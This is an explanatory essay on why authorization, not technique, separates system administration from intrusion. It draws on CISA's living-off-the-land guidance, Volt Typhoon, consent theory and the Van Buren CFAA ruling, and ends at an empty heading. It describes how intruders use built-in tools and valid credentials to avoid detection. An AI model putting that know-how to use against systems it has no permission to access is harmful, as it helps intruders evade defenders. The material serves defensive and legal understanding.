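# Authorization rather than technique as the line between computer administration and intrusion

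## How administrators and intruders come to use the same commands

Computer administration is the work of keeping an organisation's machines, accounts and networks running. Administrators create accounts for new staff, install updates, repair servers and check that last night's backup finished. Computer intrusion is entering or using a computer system without authorization, that is, without permission from someone entitled to give it. Once intruders are inside a network, much of what they do is ordinary administrative work, and they often do it with the administrators' own tools. One common way to distinguish administration from intrusion is therefore by whether the person has permission to do what they are doing. Computer-misuse laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act build on that idea. Companies that make AI models now have to consider permission too, because their models write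 administrative commands, and sometimes run them, for people the companies have never met.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has an administrator called Priya, whose administrative account is adm-04. On Tuesday morning she does three jobs. She lists the accounts on the company's network because the personnel department wants to know whether people who left in the spring still have accounts. From her own desk, she runs a command on a file server to see how much disk space is left. Then she schedules a task on that server to start the remote-support program whenever the server starts, so the help desk can still reach the server after a power cut.

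On Thursday an intruder who has stolen Priya's password signs in as adm-04 and does the same three things. The intruder wants to know which accounts are worth taking over, whether the password works on the file server, and how to get back into that server next month.

| Step | Tuesday: Priya | Thursday: the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, adm-04, Net: list the accounts on the network | 10:04, adm-04, Net: list the accounts on the network |
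| 2 | 10:09, adm-04, PsExec: run a command on the file server | 10:10, adm-04, PsExec: run a command on the file server |
| 3 | 10:15, adm-04, Task Scheduler: start the remote-support program at start-up | 10:17, adm-04, Task Scheduler: start the remote-support program at start-up |

Net and Task Scheduler come with Windows, and PsExec is a free Microsoft tool for running programs on other machines. The entries match line by line, except for the day and a difference of a minute or two in the times. The company's systems required a password on both days and received the correct one each time. Neither column shows who ran the commands or why.

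Each of the three steps is a technique, a way of doing something on a computer, described without saying who does it or why. Security specialists call the second step, going from one machine to others, "lateral movement" only when an intruder does it. The same is true of "persistence," their name for the third step, arranging to keep access over time. Priya would call these steps remote administration and a start-up task. An analyst who writes "lateral movement" in an incident report has already decided that the person was the intruder.

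### Living off the land

The intruder in the example is living off the land, which means using the tools already installed on the victim's systems instead of bringing in malicious software. The main official account of the practice is a joint guide for network defenders (CISA, 2024). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in February 2024 with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, three other US bodies and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand.

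The agencies give several reasons why intruders succeed with tools already on a system. These tools are trusted, and the intruder doesn't have to build or smuggle in anything. Older defences look for indicators of compromise, such as a file or network address that investigators have linked to earlier attacks, and these intrusions leave few of them. A built-in Windows tool also carries a valid digital signature whoever runs it. According to CISA, that signature can lead defenders to think the tool is safe for anyone to use, although it only establishes where the program came from. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the leader of the Black Basta ransomware group making the same point: "If we use standard utilities, we won't be detected".

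The guide draws on incident responses and red-team assessments. In one recent incident, intruders had held long-term access to an organisation, taken over the server that manages its accounts, and lived off the land throughout. In red-team assessments, CISA's own staff play the attacker against federal networks, or against other networks at the owner's request. CISA reports that these teams frequently use publicly known living-off-the-land techniques and that defenders rarely notice. The teams deliberately do what an intruder does, for the same immediate ends, but they commit no intrusion because the network's owner has agreed to it.

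The guide also draws on a May 2023 advisory about a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Volt Typhoon. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) gives a fuller account. The group entered the networks of American organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and kept access to some of them for at least five years. Once inside, its members rarely used malware. They moved between machines with valid administrator credentials and relied mainly on valid credentials to keep their access. Before entering a network, they studied the organisation, including its key IT staff and its users' normal behaviour. In some cases they may have kept to the victim's working hours.

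Not everything Volt Typhoon did resembled administration. It usually got in by exploiting flaws in internet-facing devices, such as firewalls, and in at least one case it ran a well-known program for extracting passwords. Priya has no reason to do either in her routine work. A red team might do both under a signed agreement with the owner.

### Why defenders miss it

Some of the weaknesses the agencies found are plain neglect. Organisations kept their default logging settings, which record too little detail to tell malicious activity from legitimate administration. Many had no record of normal activity for their analysts to compare suspicious entries with. CISA's red teams often found administrative tools open to every user. They also found that organisations had made overly broad security exceptions for PsExec because their administrators use it all the time.

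Even in well-run organisations, security staff often work apart from the IT staff they monitor, so they do not know what work is going on. In large organisations, investigating something odd can take months. Vulnerability scanners and the accounts that run routine automated management jobs also constantly perform powerful actions that look suspicious, and the resulting log entries overwhelm analysts unless someone has categorised them separately.

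Suppose a company's staff and software run 10,000 remote commands in a month and an intruder runs 20. If every remote command set off an alert, about one alert in 500 would be correct. A much better alarm that caught 90% of the intruder's commands and went off for only 1% of the legitimate ones would produce 18 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so roughly 85% of its alerts would still be for legitimate work.

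### How common it is

Security companies have since tried to measure how often attackers use living-off-the-land techniques. Bitdefender's *2025 Cybersecurity Assessment* (2025) reports that 84% of major attacks used them, based on an analysis of more than 700,000 incidents. In CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), 82% of the company's detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020.

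Both companies sell products against this kind of attack, and both measures are broad. An attack that combined one built-in tool with a lot of malware would presumably still count towards Bitdefender's 84%. According to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals love this little-known Microsoft tool a lot*, Bitdefender also looked at legitimate use and found PowerShell, Microsoft's command and scripting language, on 73% of endpoints (the computers that people and programs work on), not only on administrators' machines. A defender who treated PowerShell as a sign of intrusion would therefore have to investigate most endpoints.

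Narrower counts give lower figures. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) summarises the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Intruders used command or scripting interpreters in 45.9% of these cases, PowerShell in particular in 24%, and services for working remotely on other machines in 30.6%. These categories are close to Priya's daily work, so they are a better guide than the larger figures to how often the problem in the example arises.

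Intruders still often break in through software flaws rather than log in with stolen credentials. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Of those not caused by staff errors or insider misuse, 31% began with an exploited software flaw and 13% with abused credentials. Mandiant traced 9% of its 2025 cases to stolen credentials, down from 16% the year before. Part of the fall in Verizon's credential figure since the previous year's report comes from a new category for a kind of deception that often ends in credential abuse. Descope (2026), a company that sells login software, notes that the 13% would have been 16% under the previous year's method.

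The first step is only part of an attack, though. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a commentary by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, reports that 39% of breaches involved credential abuse at some point. Together, the figures suggest that many intruders break in through a flaw, then obtain someone's password and continue as if they worked for the company. The example of Priya describes the middle of such an intrusion better than its beginning.

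### How defenders tell the two apart

The usual remedy is a baseline, a record of what is normal on a particular network. CISA advises organisations to establish which tools and commands the holder of each powerful account typically uses, at what hours, and on which devices. Software can then compare new activity with the record and flag anything that does not fit. Two years later, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gave much the same advice on behalf of Mandiant, recommending that organisations look for departures from established baselines because fixed lists of known threats no longer suffice.

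The table's log of Thursday's session doesn't show which machine adm-04 signed in from. If Priya always does administrative work from one locked-down workstation and this session came from somewhere else, an analyst has a reason to look closer. The reason is stronger if adm-04 was signed in from two cities at once, or if Priya was on holiday.

The time of day can also help distinguish intruders from administrators. According to Sophos figures reported by IT-Online, attackers launched 88% of ransomware payloads outside business hours. But administrators also save disruptive work for the night, when nobody else needs the servers, so a 2 a.m. alert may well come from a colleague installing updates.

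The same command can be routine or suspicious depending on the role of the account that runs it. CISA notes that an ordinary office worker will typically never open a command prompt to look up a machine's network settings. Doing so is unremarkable from an administrator's account, but from a payroll clerk's account it could mean that someone has stolen the clerk's password.

Many organisations also keep change tickets, records in which one person asks for a piece of work and another approves it. If Tuesday's start-up task has a ticket and Thursday's has none, Thursday's is more suspicious, and the analyst can phone Priya to check. Some go further and grant administrative rights only for a specific need and a limited time. Software can then check the permission itself.

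The workstation, the hour, the role and the ticket are evidence of whether the person at the keyboard had permission, not properties of the command, and they can be misleading in both directions. If Priya has to rescue a failing server from a hotel room on a Sunday, without a ticket, she sets off every alarm even though she is authorized. A Volt Typhoon operator who works office hours and uses the right account may go undetected. Even afterwards, the records may not be enough to establish whether an action was authorized. In describing one confirmed compromise, CISA wrote that someone had used a built-in database tool in a "potentially unauthorized manner". The investigators knew that intruders had been on the network but still hedged about whether that use of the tool was legitimate.

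### Two claims about authorization

The idea that authorization separates administration from intrusion can mean two things, and each needs different support. The weak claim is that technique alone does not determine whether an act is an intrusion. Priya's case shows this, because she and the intruder used the same technique but only the intruder's act was an intrusion.

The strong claim is that authorization alone determines whether an act is administration or intrusion. On this view, once it is clear who had permission to do what, on which system and when, no further fact about the tools, the damage or the motive can change the answer. Logs showing that administrators and intruders ran the same commands cannot establish this claim, however many one collects. The claim can be made true by defining intrusion as an act without authorization, but then the difficulty is deciding what counts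 as authorization.

Malicious insiders are hard to classify by authorization. Mandiant traced 6% of its 2025 cases to them, and most were North Korean IT workers, who typically get hired under false identities. Their employers gave them accounts and told them to use those accounts. Investigators can't determine from a log or a baseline whether permission obtained this way counts. A court may also consider what the person meant to do or how much harm followed, which the strong claim leaves out.

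Even the weak claim creates a problem for an AI model. If someone asks for the three commands in the table and says they are the administrator, the company's security analyst could check the workstation, the rota and the ticket, or call Priya. The model normally has only the request and the user's word, and an intruder can type the same sentence. If the strong claim is also true, the deciding fact lies outside the conversation. AI companies would then need safeguards based on verified facts about who is asking and which systems the request concerns, unless some requests are so much more useful to intruders than to administrators that a model can still refuse them based on their content.

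## What authorization is, and what it is not

Authorization has five parts: who may act, on which system, what they may do, when, and who gave permission. "Priya is allowed to use the file server" doesn't specify what she may do there, for how long, or who gave her permission. The full statement is that Priya may run maintenance commands on the file server for as long as she works at the company, because the head of IT, who is responsible for the server, gave her permission. Changing just one of the five parts can make a permitted act forbidden.

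| Place | A change that makes the act unauthorized |
|---|---|
| Who acts | Her brother types the command on her laptop while she makes lunch |
| Which system | She runs it on a supplier's server that the company's network happens to reach |
| Doing what | She opens the directors' salary letters instead |
| When | She runs it a week after her last day at the company |
| By whose grant | Her only permission comes from a friend in sales, who has no say over the server |

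An owner's permission can also make a forbidden act authorized. In *Consenting to Computer Use* (2016), the law professor James Grimmelmann describes someone who sends commands to a mail program on another person's computer and so gets it to install a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, did this in 1988, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. Grimmelmann then supposes that the computer's owner had asked for a security test that included trying to install a worm, in which case the same commands are authorized.

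Priya's reasons and the results of her actions are not themselves part of the definition. An owner can still permit an act only for a certain purpose, and some of the hardest cases depend on whether the owner did so.

### Two sources of the idea

In computer science, the idea took shape as people began to share machines. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, set out permissions in a table called the access matrix. Each row stands for a user, or a program running with certain powers, and each column stands for something that needs protection, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists what that user may do to that file, such as read or write it. In a matrix for Priya's company, her row might have "run commands" under the file server and nothing under the payroll database.

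The rows of Lampson's access matrix list who can act, the columns list the systems they can act on, and the cells list what they are permitted to do. His rules for changing the cells determine who can grant permissions. A file's owner may give other users permissions for it. Other users who hold a permission may pass it on only if it carries a mark that Lampson called the copy flag. Lampson left open whether owners should be able to take permissions back, although most systems of the day let them.

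Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) also discusses when access should be allowed and when it should end. A user might want to open a file to others only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., or might withdraw someone's access while that person is still using the file. Cutting the person off at once may disrupt their work, but letting them finish may expose something the owner has just realised is sensitive.

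The same paper describes the principle of least privilege, under which every user and program should have only the permissions its job requires. The main aim is to limit the damage from accidents and errors. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings but can't print the passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to a manager of the right rank.

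Least privilege is advice about how much access to grant. Saltzer and Schroeder consider a use unauthorized if it goes against the wishes of whoever controls the information, whether or not it also bypasses the system's controls. They warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. The access matrix therefore only records somebody's decisions, and it can be out of date or wrong.

The other source is the philosophy of consent. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, points out that people change one another's rights by deciding to. A nod can permit what was forbidden a moment before. In a review of Peter Westen's book *The Logic of Consent*, Hurd wrote that consent turns trespasses into dinner parties every day. An invited guest and an uninvited one may come through the same door and eat the same soup, and differ only in whether the host consented.

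Hurd treats consent as a state of mind, which a person can have without showing it. Grimmelmann argues that owners have to express authorization, because it makes little sense to say that an owner authorized a use without telling anyone, even the user. Computer owners are also usually absent when someone uses their system, so they have to give permission in advance, through instructions, rules and the way they set the system up, and users have to work out how far it extends. Grimmelmann compares such an owner to a nineteenth-century shopkeeper who left out a box of matches for customers to light their pipes. One man took the whole box, and a court convicted him of larceny.

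### What people confuse with authorization

Authentication checks that someone holds the password, key or device belonging to an account. The intruder passed this check at Priya's company on Thursday. In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), the law professor Orin Kerr gives the example of a lost house key. Whoever finds it can open the door, but the owner never gave them permission to go in. Conversely, if Priya forgets her password, she will fail the check but is still authorized to do the work.

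Authorization is also separate from what a system's settings allow. Software has bugs and owners make mistakes, so computers often let people do things that the owner never agreed to. If "the computer let me do it" were a valid defence, no successful intruder could be guilty. Grimmelmann cites an English case of 1887 in which men used worthless pieces of metal to get cigarettes out of a vending machine. The court called it larceny, even though the machine had dispensed the cigarettes. Settings are still useful evidence of what an owner wants. For example, someone who puts up a public weather website is plainly inviting people to use it.

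Most people don't seem to treat an owner's carelessness as permission either. In *Experimental Measurement of Attitudes Regarding Cybercrime*, Graves, Acquisti and Anderson (2014) asked Americans to judge a fictional man who enters an insurance company's network through a flaw in its website and downloads customer records. Participants who read that the company had not installed the latest security updates held it more responsible than other participants did, but they did not rate the man's actions as significantly less wrongful.

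Authorization depends on permission, not intent. A neighbour who lets herself in to water the plants without being asked is trespassing, even though she means well. Installing updates is Priya's job, so she is authorized to install one even if she hopes it will fail and embarrass her manager.

Whether someone caused harm doesn't show whether they had permission. An intruder can read files for years without changing anything, while Priya might wipe the wrong drive during a repair and destroy a month of the company's work without intruding on anything. Lampson did count unauthorized reading as harm, listing reading another user's data without permission among the harms that protection should prevent. But harm defined that way depends on permission, so it can't serve as an alternative to authorization.

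### Five cases

There are four obvious places to draw the line between proper use and intrusion. Under a technique line, an act is an intrusion if it involves a method for breaking in, such as exploiting a software flaw. Under an authorization line, it is an intrusion if the person lacked permission. A purpose line depends on whether the person had an acceptable reason, and a harm line on whether anyone suffered a loss. The lines give different answers in these invented cases:

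- A thief signs in with a payroll clerk's password and copies the customer list to sell it.
- A former employee finds that her old account still works and signs in to fetch a recipe she had saved there.
- A call-centre worker at an electricity company, whose job gives her access to every customer's record, looks up her neighbour out of curiosity and tells nobody.
- A tester has a contract to try to break into three of a company's servers. He mistypes an address, breaks into a supplier's server instead, and leaves as soon as he notices.
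- A stranger finds a flaw in a charity's website, enters through it, repairs it, leaves a note and touches nothing else.

| Is it an intrusion? | Technique | Authorization | Purpose | Harm | What most people would probably say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Former employee | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, a minor one |
| Call-centre worker | No | Depends on the permission | Yes | No | She misused her access but did not break in |
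| Tester | Yes | Yes | No | No | He made an honest mistake |
| Stranger | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, but with a good excuse |

Judging by technique gives the worst results. The thief, who only typed a password, would not count as an intruder, but the tester would, even on the three servers he has a contract to attack. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* treats the password thief as the standard example of someone acting without authorization.

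Judging access by purpose or harm gives the right answer for the thief but works less well for the former employee. If only her reasons or the damage mattered, she could keep using her old account for years, provided she behaved well. If authorization is the line, she became an outsider when her job ended, even if no one closed the account. A US appeals court reached the same result in 2014 for someone who kept using a back-door account at a former employer.

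The call-centre worker is a harder case because the answer depends on what her employer permitted. She stayed within her permission if it was to open customer records, but not if it was to open them only to help customers. Kerr cites a 1968 Oregon case involving the narrower kind of permission, in which an employee who had a key to the employer's home for feeding the pets used it for another reason and was found to have trespassed. But employers often don't say which kind they mean, and American courts disagreed for years about workers who misuse access they legitimately have.

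The authorization test is most uncomfortable when applied to the tester and the stranger, because it puts them both in the same category as the thief. The tester had permission to do the same thing to another machine but got one digit wrong. US law softens this result by requiring that the person acted knowingly or intentionally, but the mistake doesn't give him the supplier's permission. The stranger also lacked permission because he didn't ask the charity before making his repair, even if it would gladly have agreed.

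Some of the discomfort comes from expecting authorization to settle both whether an act is an intrusion and how bad it is. Graves and colleagues varied Tom Smith's motive in one experiment, with 361 usable responses. Participants judged him more wrongful, and deserving of harsher punishment, when he was looking for trade secrets to sell than when he wanted to learn about security or expose corruption. In another experiment, with 479 responses, participants wanted harsher punishment when losses were $5 million rather than about $1,000, but the amount did not significantly change how wrongful they thought he was. These results show that purpose and harm affect how severely people judge a break-in. They can't show whether a good enough motive would make people stop calling it a crime, because the survey described Smith's act as a crime from the start. In the motive experiment, Smith also took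 100,000 records, unlike the stranger, who took nothing.

Sacharoff argues in the *William & Mary Law Review* that computer trespass law has a more basic problem than severity, because it can make criminals of people who have done something ordinary and innocent. Sacharoff traces this to faults in ordinary trespass law, and would probably abolish the trespass provision of the US statute. That is an argument about what to punish, and someone could accept it and still agree that the stranger entered without permission.

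### Whether "unauthorized" only means "wrongful"

A more basic objection is that calling an act unauthorized may be just another way of calling it wrong. If people describe the call-centre worker's search as unauthorized because they have already decided that she did wrong, then it is circular to say that intrusion is wrong because it is unauthorized.

Legal definitions have not done much to clarify what authorization is. Kerr points out that New York's trespass law forbids entering a building "unlawfully" and defines this as entering without being "licensed or privileged", but doesn't explain what gives anyone a licence or a privilege. Computer-trespass statutes have similar definitions, if they have any. In an earlier article, *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003), Kerr wrote that no one knew when access to a computer becomes unauthorized, and that the few courts to consider the question had given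 widely varying answers.

Avoiding this circularity requires a way to tell whether an act was authorized without first deciding whether it was wrong. Owners' statements often provide one. The tester's contract lists three servers, and anyone who reads it can see that the supplier's server isn't among them. Barriers provide another, since a password prompt shows that the owner wants to admit only some people.

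Norms, meaning shared understandings about where people may go and how, fill in much of what owners leave unstated. In Kerr's example of a flower shop on a weekday afternoon, customers know without any notice from the owner that they may come in through the unlocked front door but not through an open window. Kerr and Grimmelmann explain the Morris worm similarly, saying that users understand a mail program is for sending mail, not for installing other software.

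Being authorized under these tests is also different from being morally right. The stranger's repair was unauthorized but arguably did some good. A company's owner might authorize Priya to delete records that customers still need, which would be wrong.

Surveys suggest that ordinary people also partly separate whether an act is authorized from whether it deserves punishment. *Measuring Computer Use Norms* (Kugler, 2016) asked Americans about various kinds of computer misuse. Kerr reports that in an early version of the study, 593 participants rated how authorized an employee was to check the weather on a work computer, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The average was 2.32, yet 60% wanted no punishment, and another 32% wanted nothing worse than the equivalent of a parking ticket. Still, Kugler found that people who saw an act as less authorized tended to want more punishment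 for it.

The same results are awkward for the reply based on norms. Most of Kugler's participants thought it unauthorized to ignore a website's terms of service or use a neighbour's open wireless network, though some scholars had assumed both were implicitly allowed. Kerr answers that the survey probably didn't measure trespass norms, because if a clear norm existed, most people would want at least some punishment for breaking it. But this answer identifies a norm partly by whether people think breaking it deserves punishment, which brings wrongfulness back into the test.

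Norms can still be clear when the law is not. Howell, in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, describes how Republican staff on a US Senate committee read their Democratic colleagues' confidential memos. Nearly every committee member, from both parties, agreed that this breached confidentiality and custom, but people still argued about whether it was a crime.

For newer uses of computers, Kerr accepts that settled norms often don't exist and says that judges should choose the best rules. Grimmelmann objects that such rules are the judges' own decisions, not norms. He separates factual consent, which is what the owner expressed, from legal consent, which is what a court decides to treat as consent. People can investigate factual consent without deciding who was in the wrong, but legal consent requires a policy choice, and the circularity objection has some force there.

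One way to investigate factual consent is to imagine the person at the keyboard asking the owner for permission before starting. Grimmelmann uses this method for two real disputes. The owner would refuse the thief and, presumably, the former employee. The answer the call-centre worker gets depends on how she phrases the question. Her employer would say yes to "May I open the customer database?" and probably no to "May I look up my neighbour?", though both accurately describe what she did. Someone has to decide which description counts, and the employer's words and the system's settings may not settle it.

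## What the CFAA says and what Van Buren decided

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, did much the same thing as the call-centre worker. He was allowed to search a police database, but he looked someone up for money, which his department forbade. Federal prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against computer intrusion. The Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021 that he had not broken that law.

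### The words of the Act

Prosecutors used section 1030(a)(2) of title 18 of the US Code, which applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains" certain information. The broadest category in the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, is "information from any protected computer", which covers practically every machine with an internet connection. Assad (2022) points out in *Van Buren v. United States*, a note on the case, that just reading information can count as obtaining it.

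The Act doesn't define "without authorization", but section 1030(e)(6) defines "exceeds authorized access". People do this if they access a computer with authorization and use that access to obtain or alter information in the computer that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Much of the argument in Van Buren was about the word "so".

Neither passage mentions a particular technique or tool, such as malicious software or stolen passwords. When the intruder at Priya's company listed the accounts on the network, they obtained information from a protected computer without authorization. A prosecutor would have to prove that the intruder had no permission to be there, but would not have to prove anything about the command they used.

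Kerr found in 2003 that most other American computer-misuse laws also start from unauthorized access and add further elements to define particular crimes. The CFAA also has offences concerning damage, password trafficking and extortion, which depend on more than access.

### How the courts came to disagree

Congress passed the first version of the law in 1984, because theft and trespass laws did not fit well when an intruder copied a file and the owner still had it. According to Assad, President Reagan had taken an interest after watching *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer. The 1984 law protected classified information, financial and credit records, and government computers. The CFAA followed in 1986, and in 1996 Congress extended section 1030(a)(2) far beyond financial records. A Senate report explained that people who act "without authorization"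 would typically be outsiders, while those who "exceed authorized access" would be insiders, such as employees on their employer's network. It remained unclear what an insider had to do to commit the crime.

Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether employees exceeded their access by using it for purposes their employer prohibited. The Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits held that they could, and the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits held that they could not. In 2010 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a Social Security Administration employee in Florida who had looked up people he knew for reasons unrelated to his job. Five years later, on nearly the same facts, the Second Circuit threw out the CFAA conviction of a New York police officer who had searched a police database for a woman without any official reason.

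### The licence-plate search

Van Buren had become friendly with a local man, Andrew Albo, even though his department had warned officers to be careful around him. When Van Buren asked for a loan, Albo secretly recorded the request and complained to the sheriff's office. The recording reached the FBI, which arranged a sting to see how far the sergeant would go for money.

Albo offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in the state's law-enforcement database. Albo said the plate belonged to a woman he had met at a strip club and that he wanted to make sure she wasn't an undercover officer. The FBI had invented the entry. Van Buren searched for the plate from his patrol-car computer, using his own valid login, and told Albo he had information to share.

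The department had trained its officers not to use the database for an improper purpose, which included any personal use, so Van Buren knew he was breaking the rules. A jury convicted him, and the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the CFAA conviction, following its own 2010 decision.

Van Buren typed the same search he would have typed during a traffic stop. He was allowed to use the system and run that kind of search, and only his reason was forbidden. This made the case an unusually clear test of whether purpose matters under the Act.

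### What "so" refers to

Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote the opinion for six justices. Both sides accepted that Van Buren had permission to enter the database and had obtained information from it. They disagreed about whether he was "entitled so to obtain" that information.

The government took "so" to mean "in the circumstances in which he did it". On that reading, Van Buren could obtain licence-plate records for police work but not for a bribe. Barrett replied that "so" has to refer to something the definition has already mentioned, and the only way of obtaining information it mentions is using a computer that one has authorization to access. The question was then whether Van Buren could use the database to obtain licence-plate records, and everyone agreed that he could.

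The government objected that this reading made the word "so" superfluous. Barrett answered with the example of an employee who takes a personnel file from a part of the computer that is closed to her. Without "so" in the definition, the employee could argue that she was entitled to the file because the personnel office would have given her a printed copy. The word rules out that argument by limiting the question to whether she was entitled to obtain the file through the computer.

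Ohm's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* calls the opinion's analysis of the word "so" tedious. Barrett relied on the Act's structure and history as well as on that word.

### Gates up or down

Barrett noted that in computing, to access something means to enter it, whether it is a whole system or a part such as a file or folder. On her reading, both halves of section 1030(a)(2) therefore involve a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot access the system and, if they can, either can or cannot access a particular area within it.

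Suppose an employee may open Folder Y but not Folder X. She violates the CFAA if she takes a document from Folder X, but not if she takes one from Folder Y, even to sell it to a competitor.

Barrett argued from the Act's structure that this reading treats the two halves of the offence alike. For outsiders, who act "without authorization", the only question is whether they may access the computer. The government wanted to keep that test for outsiders and add a test of purpose for insiders, but Barrett found nothing in the text to justify the difference. She also noted that the part of the Act that lets victims sue defines "damage" and "loss" mainly in terms of technological harm, such as corrupted files. These definitions fit break-ins better than cases in which employees misuse information they were allowed to see.

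The history of the Act also helped Van Buren. The 1984 law expressly covered people who had authorization but used it "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". Congress removed those words in 1986. The deletion isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes shorten a law only to make it more readable, but it made it harder for the government to argue that liability could still depend on a user's purpose.

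### Everyday rule-breaking

As extra support for the conclusion she had already reached, Barrett wrote that the government's reading would "attach criminal penalties to a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Many employers allow their computers to be used only for business, so under that reading an employee who sent a personal email or read the news at work would commit a federal crime. Barrett thought the same reasoning might also make it a crime to break a website's rules by embellishing a dating profile or using a false name on Facebook.

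The government tried to limit the reach of its theory by arguing that only breaking rules about access would be a crime, not breaking rules about what people do with information afterwards. But one police department might forbid officers to use its database for private purposes, while another might forbid them to use information from the database for private purposes. Van Buren's conduct would break either rule, yet on the government's theory it would be a crime only in the first department. Barrett did not think criminal liability should depend on how an employer happened to word its policy.

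This seems to be the majority's most persuasive point. Employers write computer rules for many reasons, change them when they like, and rarely expect anyone to go to prison for breaking them.

### The dissent

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for No. 19-783 lists Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito as joining him.

Thomas started from property law. People usually lend or entrust something for a particular purpose, and using it for another purpose exceeds the permission. A valet may take a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. Someone with permission to enter land for one purpose trespasses by entering it for another. Thomas also gave the example of an employee who may pull a fire alarm if there is a fire, but not to delay a meeting. In his view, a police officer is entitled to obtain licence-plate records only when he has a police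 reason. Thomas considered the dispute over "so" largely a distraction, because the word "entitled" already made the circumstances relevant.

Justice Thomas, dissenting, was less worried than the majority about criminalizing everyday rule-breaking. He noted that federal law already makes many trivial acts criminal, including taking a single grain of sand from the National Mall. He also thought the Act was narrower than the majority feared, because it requires intent and concerns information "in the computer" the person has permission to use. Checking sports scores stored on a remote server therefore might not violate it.

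Thomas's account of permission is closer to ordinary usage than Barrett's. Van Buren's department had told him what the database was for, and if he had asked his chief whether he could search it for Albo, the chief would have said no. The majority could accept all of this, because it held only that breaking such a limit is not the crime in section 1030(a)(2). The valet comparison is also weaker for an office computer, which people use for dozens of tasks under rules they may have read only once, on their first day.

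### What counts as a gate

In footnote 8 of the majority opinion, Barrett wrote that the Court did not need to decide whether the gates-up-or-down test depends only on technological or "code-based" limits, or also on limits "contained in contracts or policies".

Suppose Priya's company keeps the directors' salary letters in a folder on the file server. It could block her account from opening the folder, which would be a code-based limit. Or it could leave the folder open to her account but forbid administrators, in the staff handbook, from looking inside, which would be a policy-based limit. Van Buren doesn't settle whether she would violate the CFAA by breaking the handbook's rule.

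Orin Kerr, who had filed a brief urging the Court to adopt the code-based approach, wrote on Lawfare that the footnote puzzled him at first because he had thought the basic issue in the case was whether a policy matters. The opinion can be made consistent by separating two kinds of policy. Van Buren's department let him into the database but restricted his reasons for using it, and the Court held that such a restriction doesn't count. The handbook sentence puts a whole folder off limits, whatever Priya's reasons, and the Court did not decide whether that kind of rule counts.

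In *Focusing the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021), Kerr proposed his own test, under which someone violates the Act only by bypassing an authentication gate, meaning a barrier such as a login that is meant to limit access to certain users. He sees support in the opinion, including footnote 9, where Barrett connected the gates test with the Act's ban on password trafficking. That ban assumes a kind of authorization that depends on a user's credentials.

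This test is narrower than a purely code-based one because many technical barriers don't check users' identities. For example, a website might block an internet address that has sent too many requests. A visitor who continues from another address gets around the block without bypassing a login.

| Would it violate section 1030(a)(2)? | Government's reading in Van Buren | Gates of code or policy | Gates of code only | Authentication gates only |
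|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief signs in with a stolen password | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Van Buren searches for the plate | Yes | No | No | No |
| Priya opens the unlocked folder despite the handbook | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A visitor gets round an address block on a public website | Probably | Probably | Arguably | No |

The thief in the first row passes the authentication check, so Kerr's test has to be whether the person got past a gate meant to keep people like them out, not just whether the login succeeded. A court can use authentication to find the gate, but it still has to work out whom the owner meant to let through.

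Zhao (2023), in *Gates of Computer Trespass*, also criticises the Court for not defining the gates and argues that the test should include both code-based gates and gates that authenticate users.

### Ohm's case against a code-only rule

Ohm agrees that limits based on purpose no longer count under the CFAA, and thinks the same is true of limits based on circumstances. He also expects that website terms of service will rarely, if ever, close a gate. The terms in past cases mostly restricted how or why people used a site, for instance by forbidding them to collect information automatically or to build a competing service. Even if a site's terms did put a particular page off limits, Ohm doubts that judges would treat a clause buried in a document few people read as a gate, because a gate is easy to see.

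Ohm disagrees with many other commentators about cease-and-desist letters, in which a computer's owner tells a person or company to stay away. A clear letter, like a password prompt, tells the recipient not to enter. The words "exceeds authorized access" give no reason to recognise a restriction that took ten hours of programming but not one that took ten hours of legal work, and Ohm thinks a code-only rule would give programmers a power over the law that other people lack.

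The main objection is that companies would use such letters against journalists and researchers who copy information from public websites. Ohm has done this kind of copying for more than 25 years and takes the worry seriously. He would require a letter to be clear and conspicuous, and suggests that courts might disregard one whose only legal basis is the CFAA. He also finds it persuasive that a password prompt shouldn't count as a gate when the website gives an account to anyone who asks.

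Ohm is right that the statutory text doesn't mention code. Kerr's rule is easier to apply in practice, because people can usually tell when they have reached a login, whereas a letter's force may depend on who sent it and on what legal grounds.

### What appeals courts have decided since

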